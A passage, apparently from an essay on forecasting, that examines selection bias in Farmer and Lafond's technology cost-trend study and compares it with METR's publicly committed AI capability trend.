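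The systematic studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by about 13% a year. They chose which technologies to drop using the complete data, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They got similar results when they reran the analysis on random halves of the remaining technologies, but this doesn't correct for the bias because those halves also left out the dropped technologies.

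About three quarters of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of their data series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making plastics and other chemicals from oil, so some of the steadiest trends in the sample may have been about to break.

By March 2025, METR had publicly committed to a measure and a growth rate, so its trend has the same selection problem only up to that date. The results since then are a fair test of that one trend, but they cover less than two years. There is no comparable record for AI measures that were proposed in 2025 and have not been examined since.
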